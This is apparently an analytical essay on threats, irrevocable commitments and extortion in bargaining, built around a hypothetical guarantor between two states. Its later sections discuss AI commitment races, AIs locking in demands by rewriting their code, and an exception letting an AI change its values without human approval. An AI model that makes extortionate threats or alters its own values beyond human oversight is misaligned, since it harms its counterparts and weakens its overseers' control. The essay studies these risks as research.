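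But North could also use a stake to support the limit. It might deposit 100 and forfeit it if South breaks the limit and North fails to close a trade route that both states value. The mechanism is the same as in the island case. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968, reprinting a 1959 lecture) treats deterrence and blackmail as the same art of influencing someone's choice by threats. In both, threateners have to make it plausible that they would carry out a punishment that also hurts them. An enforcer that looked only at the mechanism could not tell whether it was supporting deterrence or blackmail.

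An enforcer with some discretion would be less useful to a threatener. Schelling notes that a threat loses force if the victim can see any way for the threatener to avoid carrying it out, so the terms should leave as little as possible to judgment. If South expects the guarantor to examine North's stake and perhaps return it, South has more reason to refuse. The same doubt would weaken the stake that protects the limit, unless both states could predict that the guarantor would approve it.

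### How threats move a bargain

North makes one demand, which South can accept or refuse. But often the parties negotiate over how to divide something, and each tries to make failed talks look worse for the other. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's earlier theory of bargaining to cover such threats. An umpire in the model holds the players to the threats they chose, which makes it a natural model of a guarantor.

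*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) summarises the model in two stages. The players first choose their threats independently. These threats fix the *disagreement outcome*, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. They then divide the gains using the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement outcome.

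Suppose they have a total of T to share. Call the first player's share x, and call their disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂. The solution maximises

(x − d₁) × (T − x − d₂)

The two factors always add up to T − d₁ − d₂, whatever x is. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so x − d₁ = T − x − d₂. This gives

x = (T + d₁ − d₂) ÷ 2

If the total is 10 and both sides get nothing when talks fail, each receives 5. If the first player can commit to an action that would leave it with −1 and the other with −5 if talks fail, its share becomes (10 − 1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7, and the other player gets 3. Each gains 8 compared with the disagreement outcome, but the first player starts from −1 and the other from −5.

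Without an enforcer, this threat would fail. If the talks broke down, the first player would lose 1 by carrying it out and gain nothing, so the other player could ignore it and insist on 5. The enforcer therefore shifts 2 from the other player to the first, who has the better threat. They still share 10, and the threat remains unused.

Only the difference between d₁ and d₂ affects the split. A player gains by finding a threat that hurts the other side more than itself, so enforceable threats favour the party with less to lose, which is not necessarily the richer or more productive one. If the second player had an equally good threat and the harms added together, the disagreement outcome would be −6 for each. The players would return to an even split, but if talks failed, they would be 12 worse off in total than without the threats.

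Threatening to destroy the installation wins North the island in Schelling's analysis but gains it nothing in Nash's model, because the destruction would cost each state 50 and leave the difference between their disagreement payoffs unchanged. Schelling explains in a note that Nash's players only decide what will happen if they fail to agree. They do not demand a particular outcome, and either can escape his own threat by agreeing to something else. If players could bind themselves irrevocably to one demand, the first to do so would easily win.

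The guarantor's rules could therefore make a large difference. If the guarantor let North lodge an order to destroy the installation "unless South and North reach some agreement", the threat would have little effect on the split, because both would suffer equally if they failed to agree. If it allowed "unless South cedes the island", North could take the island. Restricting parties to the first kind of order would not help a state that would lose much more than its rival if they failed to agree.

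Earlier theorists had mostly taken enforcement for granted. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) recalls that Reinhard Selten, in a 1964 paper, credited Schelling with raising important questions about how people commit themselves to promises and threats, and noted that the cooperative approach to game theory had assumed these problems away. A guarantor would make that approach's assumption true by enforcing the commitments parties make.

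It may not be enough for the guarantor to enforce agreements and ignore threats, as a model by Abreu and Pearce suggests. In the model, two players interact over many periods while they bargain. They can sign a binding contract at any time, but nobody enforces their threats. Each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan. A rational player can imitate such a type by demanding the share that Nash's theory gives it, carrying out its Nash threat in every period and waiting for the other side to concede. As the chance of a truly stubborn opponent approaches zero, this strategy guarantees a rational player almost its full share under Nash's theory.

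So in a long relationship, reputation can make threats believable without an umpire. Abreu and Pearce's *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* likewise finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's original setting. The 2007 result depends on some strong assumptions, including that stubborn players truthfully announce their plans at the start. But it suggests that long-standing rivals could still use threats against each other if a guarantor refused to enforce them. The refusal would matter more for threats that a state could carry out only once, or only by ruining itself, because the state would then have little use for a reputation for following through.

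### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Smart contracts have given computer scientists a practical reason to study these questions. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model a smart contract as a device that removes some of a player's own future moves. A player may want to remove the sensible alternatives to carrying out a threat, because others will then believe the threat. Being able to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy an empty one.

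*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) builds on this model. An *absolute commitment* is irrevocable and can depend on the other players' commitments. The paper's example is the letters of last resort, in which a British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. A letter that orders retaliation may deter an attack. But an enemy who can read the letter could prevent that commitment by first ordering its own submarines to strike if the letter orders retaliation. The prime minister would then have to choose between provoking an attack and leaving the country defenceless.

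Their simplest example is a smaller version of North's island. One player decides whether to give a coin to the other, who can then start a nuclear war that destroys them both. Without commitments, the owner keeps the coin, because the other player would never start a war over it. If the other player can first commit to starting the war unless he gets the coin, the owner hands it over. The commitment raises the threatener's payoff from 0 to 1 and lowers the owner's from 1 to 0.

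In larger games, it is harder to see what a threatener can extract. For games with two players who can see all earlier moves, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach provide an algorithm that works backwards from the possible endings. Its central step is called "threaten". Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and write x₂ for what the victim gets from outcome x. Then

threaten(A, B) = all outcomes x in A for which some outcome y in B has y₂ < x₂

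The threatener can push the victim into outcome x if some other available outcome, y, is worse for the victim. When the victim chooses between two branches of the game, the algorithm keeps only the outcomes on each branch that the threatener could enforce by threatening something worse for the victim on the other. When the threatener moves, it keeps every outcome he could bring about. Finally, he picks his favourite of the remaining outcomes.

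In the coin game, the owner can give the coin away or keep it. Giving it away leaves the owner with 0. Keeping it leads either to peace, which leaves the owner with 1, or to war, which is far worse than 0. The threatener can therefore force the owner to give up the coin by threatening war, or induce the owner to keep it by promising peace. The only outcome he cannot induce is war, because the owner can always avoid it by handing over the coin.

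The formula does not include how much y would hurt the threatener. A war that would destroy him is as good a threat as a small fine, provided he is really bound to start it. This agrees with Schelling's point about the toast. The result also assumes that the victim is rational and fully informed and that the machinery never fails, which are much safer assumptions in a small program than in a dispute between states.

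Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if letting the players make such commitments, in any order, would not change its outcome. The coin game is not resilient. A computer can check resilience quickly for two players with full information. With more than two players the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. A guarantor could therefore check a simple bargain between North and South for openings to extortion, but might not be able to check a complicated treaty with many members.

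Other members may be able to help a victim, depending on when they can commit. In one of Landis and Schwartzbach's three-player examples, one player threatens another. If the third player can commit before either of them, it can arrange to spoil the threat, and the threatener gives up. The third player cannot help if it can commit only after the others, because the threatener knows that the third player will then do what suits it best.

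### Two ways to design an escrow

Landis and Schwartzbach also tested two published designs for an escrow smart contract between a buyer and a seller. Both are provably safe against ordinary cheating, so honest trade is each side's best choice if the other trades honestly, but only one is Stackelberg resilient.

The vulnerable design, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, is for digital goods. The seller pays a deposit and publishes a code that identifies the correct file. The buyer pays the price and an equal deposit. The seller then delivers either the correct file or a wrong one, and the buyer accepts or disputes it. If the buyer disputes it, the program checks the file against the code, and whoever was at fault loses their deposit.

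Suppose the file is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and each deposit is 20. For simplicity, the table leaves out the file's value to the seller.

| What happens | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct file, buyer accepts | 40 | 60 |
| Correct file, buyer disputes it falsely | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong file, buyer disputes it | 0 | −20 |

The seller can commit to sending the wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing a correct one. The buyer gets 20 if he gives in and nothing if he refuses, so he commits to a false complaint and loses his deposit. The program works as its designers intended, but it punishes a buyer whose only fault was giving in to a threat.

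This simplified attack is a weak example of extortion because the seller gets 60 either way. Landis and Schwartzbach therefore have to assume that sellers are "weakly malicious" and will harm a buyer when it costs them nothing. A seller who could use the threat to demand extra money would have a more ordinary motive. The simplified attack also fails if the deposit exceeds 40, but in the full version of the design, where players can also submit meaningless data, the attack works with a deposit of any size.

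The attack works only if the buyer can make commitments too. If only the seller can, the buyer waits for the correct file and then accepts it, because by then the seller has no further move. The buyer is exposed to the threat because he can bind himself in advance, just as a voter who could prove how he had voted would be easier to intimidate.

In Schwartzbach's resilient design, the buyer pays the price into escrow. If he disputes the delivery, he adds a deposit, and the seller can either give up the money or match the deposit and go before a judge, which may be a person or another outside source of information. The judge is right more often than not. Suppose the price and the deposits are all 60 and the judge is wrong 10% of the time. An honest sale earns the seller 60. If the seller instead forces the buyer to complain falsely and then contests the complaint, he has a 90% chance of gaining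 60 and a 10% chance of losing 60, which averages 48, so he has no reason to provoke the dispute. Under some further conditions on the design, the buyer would also rather suffer the threatened non-delivery than give in.

These results show that parties can misuse a safe agreement by lodging another commitment next to it. A guarantor that reviewed each request separately could approve the escrow, then approve the seller's order about which file to send, and miss their combined effect. North's demand for the island also links two separate matters, the installation and the island. Schelling saw a similar danger in trade talks, where one side may threaten to raise an unrelated tariff, and suggested that negotiators are safer if they have no authority to discuss anything outside the agenda.

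Commitments of this kind can also let a group exploit an outsider. Landis and Schwartzbach describe their earlier work on the fees that users pay to have their transactions included in a blockchain. The first user to commit can get his transaction included free and force the others into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users gain, and the operator loses the fees it would have collected. When North and South sign the launch contract, East is in a similar position to the operator.

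### Cooperation and extortion from the same devices

So far, commitments have mostly helped one side take something from the other, but they can also make cooperation possible where it otherwise wouldn't be. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves how far both possibilities extend.

One of their examples is a divorce in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive. As in a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual aggression. Each can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side's lawyer is also flexible, and is aggressive otherwise. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they cooperate, even if they don't trust each other and play the game only once. Neither gains by switching to a tough lawyer, because the other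 side's lawyer would then become aggressive.

Conditional commitments have to be well defined. If two shops both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each side's commitment device respond to the other's device rather than to the final action. A newspaper could do the same by printing only advertisements that name a definite price for every advertisement a competitor might post. A guarantor would need a similar rule before accepting conditional orders.

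Their theorem covers every game with two players and a finite number of moves. In any such game, a suitable set of commitment devices can support any achievable pair of average payoffs, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the other did its worst. The name comes from an older "folk theorem", which gives the same range of outcomes for games that people play repeatedly. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends this line of work to players who have private information and can reveal it conditionally.

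Commitments can support a very wide range of outcomes. In another example, two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Commitments can support a fair lottery, in which each player wins half the time and gets 5 on average. They can also support a lottery in which one player wins eight times out of ten. That player then gets 8 on average and the other gets 2, the same as if both had fought.

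North and South face the same choice over the limit. If both keep it, each gets 0, and if both break it, each gets −10. In the fair arrangement, each state commits to keeping the limit if the other does the same. But North could lodge a different plan, in which South always keeps the limit and North may break it in three years out of ten, chosen by lot. If South does not sign up, North will break the limit every year. Under the plan, North gains 20 in each year it breaks the limit, an average of 6 a year, while South loses 30 in those years, an average of 9 a year. South would lose 10 a year without a deal, so it is better off signing. If South commits to keeping the limit only under this plan, North cannot gain by changing its mind either, so the plan is as stable as the fair one.

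The devices in the theorem are voluntary in that each player can refuse to commit and play the original game. This does little to protect South, because North's device punishes a refusal, which also weakens the argument from consent. By signing the unequal plan, South shows that it prefers that plan to having no limit, but it also prefers the fair plan to having no limit. To learn whether South had much choice, a guarantor would have to know what North had committed to do if South refused.

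Kalai and colleagues set out to map what is mathematically possible, and they leave open which devices are realistic. Their theorem does not predict that extortion will be common. People who know they could end up on either side may settle on the fair plan because it is the obvious one. But the theorem shows that even with a rich set of commitments, a guarantor's power is not enough by itself to ensure cooperation.

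The designer of a guarantor can choose which devices to offer. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018), a preliminary draft, studies this choice and proves that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome, meaning one in which no player could do better without another doing worse. This result is more encouraging than the folk theorem, but an efficient outcome can still involve extortion. If South paid North 9 a year to keep a limit that both states want, no other arrangement would be better for both. The designer would need another standard to judge whether North should be able to demand the money.

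## Races to commit first

When both sides can bind themselves, the advantage goes to whoever does so first. Schelling considers what would happen if everyone belonged to the "cross my heart" cult. The first offer would end the bargaining. If the house buyer swears that he will pay $16,000 and no more, the seller can only accept or refuse, and she accepts. If she speaks first and names $19,000, he pays it.

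Now suppose they have to bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer when he signs it, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer may sign an offer of $16,000 the same day the seller signs one at $19,000. Neither can then change price, so they lose a sale that both wanted. Before signing, each has to consider that the other may already have signed.

When the post is slow, a person who cannot receive letters has an advantage, as long as the other side knows they cannot be reached. If North cannot reach South, no letter from North will stop South from signing, because South will not know what North has done. North can then avoid a deadlock only by holding back.

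*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the same danger among advanced AIs. Kokotajlo considers "consequentialists", meaning agents that look only at the expected consequences of their choices and ignore how those choices came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it has a reputation to protect. Each therefore gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have done. The order on the calendar doesn't matter, because an AI that commits on Friday without having learned of or predicted its rival's commitment on Monday has not been influenced by it.

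As a group, these agents would do better to think longer before committing, but each has a reason to hurry. Even commitments meant to be fair can clash. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies, but one defines a reasonable demand by Nash's bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Suppose there are 10 units to share, and North could use all of them but South could use at most 5. Nash's solution gives each side 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives North about 6.7 and South about 3.3. If North insists on 6.7 and South on 5, they fight, even though each demands only what it thinks is fair.

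Kokotajlo was not certain that this is a big problem. People seldom fight over such things, but he gave several reasons why AIs might fight over them more often. An AI can make a lasting commitment by changing its code, others may find that commitment easier to believe, and some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. He also pointed out that brutal threats and damaging fights happen among humans, especially where there is no government.

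### A pie of 10

Suppose North and South have 10 units to divide. If both stay flexible, they get 5 each. Either can bind itself to demand 8. If only one does, the other accepts the remaining 2, because refusing would leave it with nothing. If both do, they both get nothing.

Let p be the chance that South commits. North then expects 8 × (1 − p) if it commits and 2 × p + 5 × (1 − p) if it stays flexible. The two are equal when p = 0.6. Below that, North should commit, and above it, North should stay flexible. So in the equilibrium where both states behave alike, each commits with probability 0.6. They clash 36% of the time, and each expects 3.2 instead of the 5 it would get if both stayed flexible.

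There are also two equilibria in which one state always commits and the other always gives way. These avoid clashes, but each state wants to be the one that commits, and nothing in the situation determines which it should be.

Larger demands make clashes more frequent and lower each state's expected payoff. If the states can bind themselves only to a demand of 6, each commits 20% of the time, they clash 4% of the time, and each expects a payoff of 4.8. With a demand of 9, they clash 64% of the time and each expects 1.8.

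The result also depends on what a guarantor does with one-sided demands, assuming that the states have no other way to bind themselves.

| Guarantor's rule | What the states do | Chance of a clash | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one-sided demands | Both stay flexible | 0 | 5 |
| Accept them and publish them at once | Each tries to be first | 0 | 5, minus the cost of speed |
| Accept them only in sealed, simultaneous rounds | Each commits 60% of the time | 36% | 3.2 |
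| Hold sealed rounds and cancel demands that clash | Both commit, and both demands lapse | 0 | 5 |

Immediate publication prevents clashes because the slower state sees the demand for 8 and settles for 2. But coming first is worth 6 more than coming second, so both will spend money on speed. Suppose the bigger spender always wins and neither gets its money back. In equilibrium, each spends a random amount between 0 and 6, averaging 3, and is left with 2 on average. That is less than the 3.2 it would expect in sealed rounds with clashes. The states may also commit before they understand what they are demanding.

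Publication works only if each side sees the other's demand before lodging its own. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, published an agenda that begins with a case where this fails. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in their demands before either sees the other's, as in Schelling's exchange of letters.

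If the guarantor instead cancels clashing demands, a state that commits gets 5 rather than 2 if the other also commits, and 8 rather than 5 if the other doesn't. Both therefore commit, the guarantor cancels both demands, and the states divide the pie evenly.

### When commitments sometimes fail

In practice a commitment may not hold, because a government can find a way to back down. In the economist Vincent Crawford's 1982 model of this, both sides make demands, and if these are incompatible, each decides whether to back down, knowing privately how much doing so would hurt it. According to Dutta's summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), disagreement is possible, and the risk of it is unavoidable when backing down is unlikely to do much harm to the side that does it.

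The pie example shows how weak commitments can make conflict unavoidable. Suppose an attempt to commit to 8 works half the time, and a state whose attempt fails becomes flexible again. If South tries to commit, North expects 3.75 by trying too and 3.5 by not trying. If South doesn't try, North expects 6.5 by trying and 5 by not trying. Both states therefore try, and they both succeed and clash a quarter of the time. Holding back makes sense only when attempts work at least 60% of the time. With perfectly reliable commitments, clashes rise from 25% to 36%, and each state's average falls from 3.75 to 3.2.

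*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* reports a bleaker finding from Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen in 2008, that attempts to commit to aggressive, incompatible demands could be unavoidable if the parties can make them only before negotiating and the attempts may fail. In their model, both sides try to claim everything at stake, according to *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025). A side that faces such a demand gets nothing by giving in, so it loses little by making the same demand, and it gains if the other's attempt fails. If each attempt independently works 90% of the time, both succeed and clash 81% of the time.

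Other models give more hopeful results. Chlaß and Miettinen note that when both sides can choose to back down and know what each would lose by doing so, bargaining wastes nothing and commitments affect only who gets more. This is some reason to prefer a known, limited forfeit to an irrevocable order, since each state can work out whether the other will yield.

The voting rule matters when there are many parties. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that if everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium in which commitments cause waste. Waste is avoidable only if commitments are reliable enough and the group is small enough. Under majority rule, even when a large majority is required, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can go ahead without a member who demands too much. The resulting agreement might leave that member with very little, though.

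### How people use commitments

In the laboratory, people who can bind themselves are less aggressive than these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students in Germany play 16 rounds in pairs, dividing €12 with a new partner each round. One student proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

In one version of the experiment, responders could first bind themselves to reject anything below a chosen figure. A selfish responder should have demanded €10, which would have left the proposer no better off than with no deal, but nobody did. In another version, both students could bind themselves at the same time. Across the two versions, responders committed to an average of about €6.45. When both could commit, by the last rounds nearly all of them demanded €5 or €6, and almost every pair reached a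 deal. By then, pairs who could commit were 21 to 26 percentage points more likely to agree than pairs playing the ordinary game.

Commitments seem to have helped these students settle on an even split. Chlaß and Miettinen think people return considerate treatment and want both sides to have similar opportunities. A responder who demands only half leaves the proposer with an acceptable choice.

People may also overlook how useful a strong commitment would be. *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* reports an experiment in which responders chose a minimum offer and how much they would lose by accepting less. Fewer than 40% chose a loss large enough to make their position fully credible, although proposers were more likely to give way to those who did.

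A competing idea of fairness can help the side with commitment power. Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, asked 172 people to act as department heads dividing a salary budget. The better performer had received 75% in the past. In one version, whoever had scored higher on a quiz could make an irrevocable final offer at any time. This helped that person, but most settlements still fell between an even split and the old 75–25 division.

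*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) tested whether people learn to gain an advantage by staying uninformed. The 254 participants in Copenhagen played a game in which two players, one after the other, each demanded a share of 100 points. If the demands totaled more than 100, both players got nothing. In one version, the second player could announce beforehand that she would not look at the first player's demand.

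| Second player's choice, known to the first | First player's average demand | Second player's average points | Total points for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 63.3 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| Refuse to look | 49.6 | 46.3 | 92.4 |

Fewer than 40% of second players refused to look in the first round, but more than 85% did so near the end. Refusing helped the second player only if the first player knew about it. In a version where the first player did not know, pairs in which the second player refused to look earned only 45.2 points in total. The first player still demanded about 60 and the second about 49, so their demands were often incompatible. A state that stops reading the guarantor's register should therefore make sure that its rival knows.

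These experiments are good evidence that commitments don't have to lead to constant clashes. But the participants had small stakes, many chances to learn and an obvious even split. North and South might demand an island only once, and they have no obvious way to divide it.

### AI agents with contracts

Recent experiments with AI agents mostly concern contracts that both sides accept. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games where each player gains by exploiting the others. In the ordinary one-shot games, the models consistently chose the selfish option. The paper then tested repeated play, reputations, contracts and mediators, and found that contracts and mediators worked best. Contracts let players agree on payments that depended on their actions. A mediator acted for every player who delegated to it, and chose its actions based on which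 players had delegated.

Cooperation under these arrangements increased further in a simulated population where the more successful models became more common. This suggests that competition need not destroy cooperation if agents have a trustworthy enforcer, but it does not show how the models would use an enforcer that accepted demands from one side alone.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of AI agents cross a small board using coloured chips, which they often had to obtain from each other. The agents could negotiate a contract before they moved, and they cooperated better with these contracts than with ordinary trading. In one type of contract, a program transferred the promised chips automatically, and an agent that could not supply a promised chip scored zero. This penalty was far larger than the chip's value,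 since an unused chip was worth 5 points and an agent that crossed by the shortest route with its own chips would score 70.

Without enforcement, AI agents' promises may be unreliable. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that current agents break contracts when it suits them. They also negotiated worse contracts than a simple program that made gradual concessions, and failed to include useful exceptions. Agents that write poor contracts might also write poor irrevocable demands, though the experiment did not test this.

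*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it supports cooperation but can also enable extortion and brinkmanship. The experiments above give good evidence of the benefits, but the closest evidence on the dangers still comes from theory and from experiments with people.

### Commitments that give way

One proposed remedy is to make each side's commitment depend on the other's. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) trains AI agents in a game where they first propose actions and then decide whether to commit to them. The proposals are binding only if every agent commits; otherwise, they all choose freely. Under this rule, North gains nothing by committing alone to 8, because South can decline and the two states go back to an even split.

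A state might instead add an escape clause to its own demand, so that the demand lapses if the other state has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would be enough. If South knows that North will withdraw its demand when the two clash, South can exploit this by making a firm demand. North may therefore prefer to leave the clause out.

In the pie example, two states with escape clauses get 5 each. A state without the clause gets 8 against a state that has it, and two states without it get nothing. These are the same results as before, so the states would now race to make demands without escape clauses. A guarantor can avoid this by applying the clause to every demand, as it does when it cancels both sides' demands after a clash. This fails if a state can make a firm demand in some other way.

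The parties could also leave themselves room to revise a commitment when they learn more. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He imagines how badly that would have gone if she had been able to bind herself. A guarantor might let North withdraw its demand for the island if a survey found that the island was worthless. South could not trigger this clause by being stubborn, so the clause is harder to exploit than one that responds to South's own demands, but South could try to influence the survey. Every way out also makes the commitment less certain, and when attempts to commit often fail, both states still try to commit first. They lose less to clashes than they would if commitments were perfectly firm.

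### Making conflict less destructive

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The usual approach is to reduce the damage from a conflict while the parties keep bargaining as if the damage were unchanged. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this is promising because the parties don't have to agree on a fair division or weaken their demands.

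In one version, which uses a *surrogate goal*, South builds a cheap replica of the installation and arranges to respond to threats against the replica exactly as it would to threats against the real one. North is then just as likely to get the island by threatening the replica, and it loses less if it has to carry out the threat. If South refuses to give up the island, the guarantor destroys the replica and both states keep the installation.

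Another version is a *renegotiation program*. In the Center's example, two AIs submit programs, one demanding 50% of what they are negotiating over and the other 80%. These demands are incompatible, so one AI's program triggers a doomsday device. Each AI could add an instruction to fight without the device, which would apply only if they clash and both have added it. Their demands would stay the same.

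The main difficulty is that people who expect a conflict to be less harmful may demand more. The agenda cites a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues that gives conditions under which each side would want to take part. The paper's improvement leaves neither side worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded. In the pie example, each state would get 2 after a clash instead of nothing.

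If the states still committed 60% of the time, each would average 3.92 instead of 3.2. But if they took the milder result into account, both would always commit. If the other state committed, a state would get 2 whether or not it committed too. If the other stayed flexible, it would get 8 by committing and 5 by staying flexible. Each state would therefore get only 2, so the improvement would leave both worse off by changing their demands.

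The Center recognises this danger. It expects a party to join only if joining doesn't encourage the other to demand more, and it is still working out how to define and ensure that. A guarantor would struggle to check this condition, because it would have to know what North would have demanded if conflict had stayed as destructive as before.

Early decisions could also rule out these improvements. If developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, it might be unable to adopt a surrogate goal after a war has left no humans to ask. The Center suggests an exception for this case. A guarantor whose terms nobody could amend might create a similar problem.

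### Whether advanced AIs would solve the problem

Some people expect very capable AIs to avoid these clashes without help. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that there is little time pressure, because an AI can think for as long as it likes before committing, provided it has not read the other's commitment. Since the other AI will do the same, their demands will probably be compatible.

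The post also proposes a graded punishment for demands that overlap. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand left over, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51% of a pie, each ends up with 47%, so they lose little from a small misjudgement. But if both demand 60%, each ends up with 20%, and if both demand more than two thirds, both get nothing. The proposal depends on the AIs guessing each other's demands fairly accurately.

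The author soon became less certain of the solution, giving it a 75% chance of working, and a few days later found what might be a fatal flaw. Suppose an AI meets a rival that has bound itself to an extreme demand and will not respond to anything. The AI gains by yielding if the rival bound itself before it could know that the AI would yield. An AI might therefore add an exception for such rivals, which would make extreme demands worthwhile again. A commenter replied that refusing an unfair offer punishes the earlier decision to make it, even if the party that made the decision can no longer change its mind. The punishment works only if that party anticipated the refusal.

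Kokotajlo had already argued that intelligence may not be enough, because an AI has an incentive to commit early, before it is as wise as it will eventually be. A brilliant AI may therefore be stuck with a foolish commitment from its past. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements, but isn't certain enough to rely on it. It has found that current models mostly reason poorly about such improvements, even when given a lot of context.

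More intelligent AIs would probably clash by accident less often, since they should be better at predicting each other and finding an obvious compromise. But committing first would still give an advantage. Both states in the pie example calculate perfectly, and they still clash 36% of the time.

### What a guarantor does to the race

Governments already race to commit without a guarantor. Schelling describes leaders who make public statements so that voters will not let them concede, and negotiators who work under a law that their legislature cannot change in time. These methods are uncertain, and some governments can use them more easily than others. A guarantor that accepted every one-sided demand would give all its members a fast, reliable substitute. This would speed up the race and probably make it more destructive.

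If a guarantor refused such demands, the states would still have their older methods. If those work half the time, North and South still clash a quarter of the time and get 3.75 each on average. To get the full 5, they would also have to stop using the older methods against each other.

They could do this by each promising not to bind itself to a one-sided demand by any other means, and to pay the other if it did. Even a perfectly reliable device raises a state's share only from 5 to 8 against a flexible rival, so any payment above 3 would remove the gain if the guarantor could always prove the breach. Proof should be easier than for a secret breach of the limit, because North's demand has no effect unless South knows about it. A machine that enforces a demand would be a clear breach, but it would be harder to decide whether a leader's public vow counts as one. A state that never joined the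 agreement could still use any device it liked.

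## What to do when the moment to punish arrives

No sanction prevents every breach. Governments miscalculate, lose control of their agencies or are replaced, and then somebody has to decide whether to carry out the punishment. If the punishment is a payment, the injured side at least receives some money, but the decision is harder when the punishment only destroys something.

Suppose the installation is worth 50 each to North and South, and they tell the guarantor to destroy it if either state is proved to have broken their limit. The guarantor proves half of all breaches, so a state that breaks the limit gains 20 but expects to lose 25. A reckless new government in South breaks the limit anyway, and the guarantor proves it. South has gained 20 and North has lost 30. By now that government has fallen, and its successor has no wish to break the limit again. If the guarantor follows its instructions,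 each state will lose 50, and neither will be any safer.

Schelling pointed out that both sides want to undo a threat that has failed, because it no longer serves any purpose, but that they disagree about how. South would pay up to 50 to save the installation. North wants compensation for the breach, but it would also pay up to 50 to prevent the destruction. Any payment up to 50 in either direction leaves both better off than losing the installation, but they may still be haggling when time runs out. If they split the benefit evenly, neither pays anything and South keeps its gain of 20. A government that expects this outcome has little reason to fear the order.

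The two states may also try to persuade the guarantor that the order does not apply. Schelling describes how a negotiator can help an opponent out of a commitment by showing that it never bound him. Both states have reason to look for such an argument, and North may withdraw the evidence it supplied a week earlier.

Destroying the installation after a breach never does any good, so if everyone knows that the guarantor relents whenever punishment would do no good, the order deters nobody. But a guarantor that never relents will eventually destroy something valuable against the wishes of everyone it serves.

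The guarantor has a little room between these two policies. If it spared the installation at random in one proved case out of ten, a state that broke the limit would still expect to lose 22.5. At one in five, the expected loss falls to 20, no more than the state gained by breaking the limit. A larger sanction would let the guarantor spare the installation more often, but it would do more damage whenever it was carried out. The guarantor could also pretend to be strict and secretly relent, but states that inspect it before trusting it would probably find the hidden instruction.

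### Whether a warning is enough

Perhaps the guarantor may destroy the installation simply because everyone knew that it would. Alexander (1980) defends something close to this view in *The Doomsday Machine*. He imagines a satellite that detects every crime and can tell what the criminal was thinking. It kills anyone who knowingly commits a crime without an excuse, even if the crime is overstaying in a parking space. Everyone knows about the satellite, and nobody can stop it after the crime.

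Most of the people Alexander asked thought hanging pickpockets was excessive, and the satellite seems worse. But he compares the satellite to a burglar who phones a homeowner to say he is going to break in. The burglar has a bad heart, and he asks the owner to leave the valuables in plain sight because a long search might kill him. The owner hides them on a high shelf and comes home to find the burglar dead. Alexander expects few readers to call this an excessive punishment, or to think that a castle owner must drain his moat because a thief says he cannot swim.

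He then looks for a morally important difference between the moat and the satellite. It does not seem to matter whether the danger catches every intruder or only one in three, or whether it kills at once or after a year, as a slow snake venom might. He concludes that a harm meant to prevent wrongdoing need not be proportionate to the wrong. It is enough that the wrongdoer had no right to act as he did and had adequate notice of the threat, so that his gamble was fair, though bad.

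These two conditions rule out North's demand for the island, since South has a right to keep it. But they allow the payment of 600 and almost any other sanction for a real breach. Alexander accepts that a sheriff may clear 500 sunbathers off a courthouse lawn by setting up an automatic machine gun and giving them five minutes to leave. Many people will see this as a sign that the theory is wrong.

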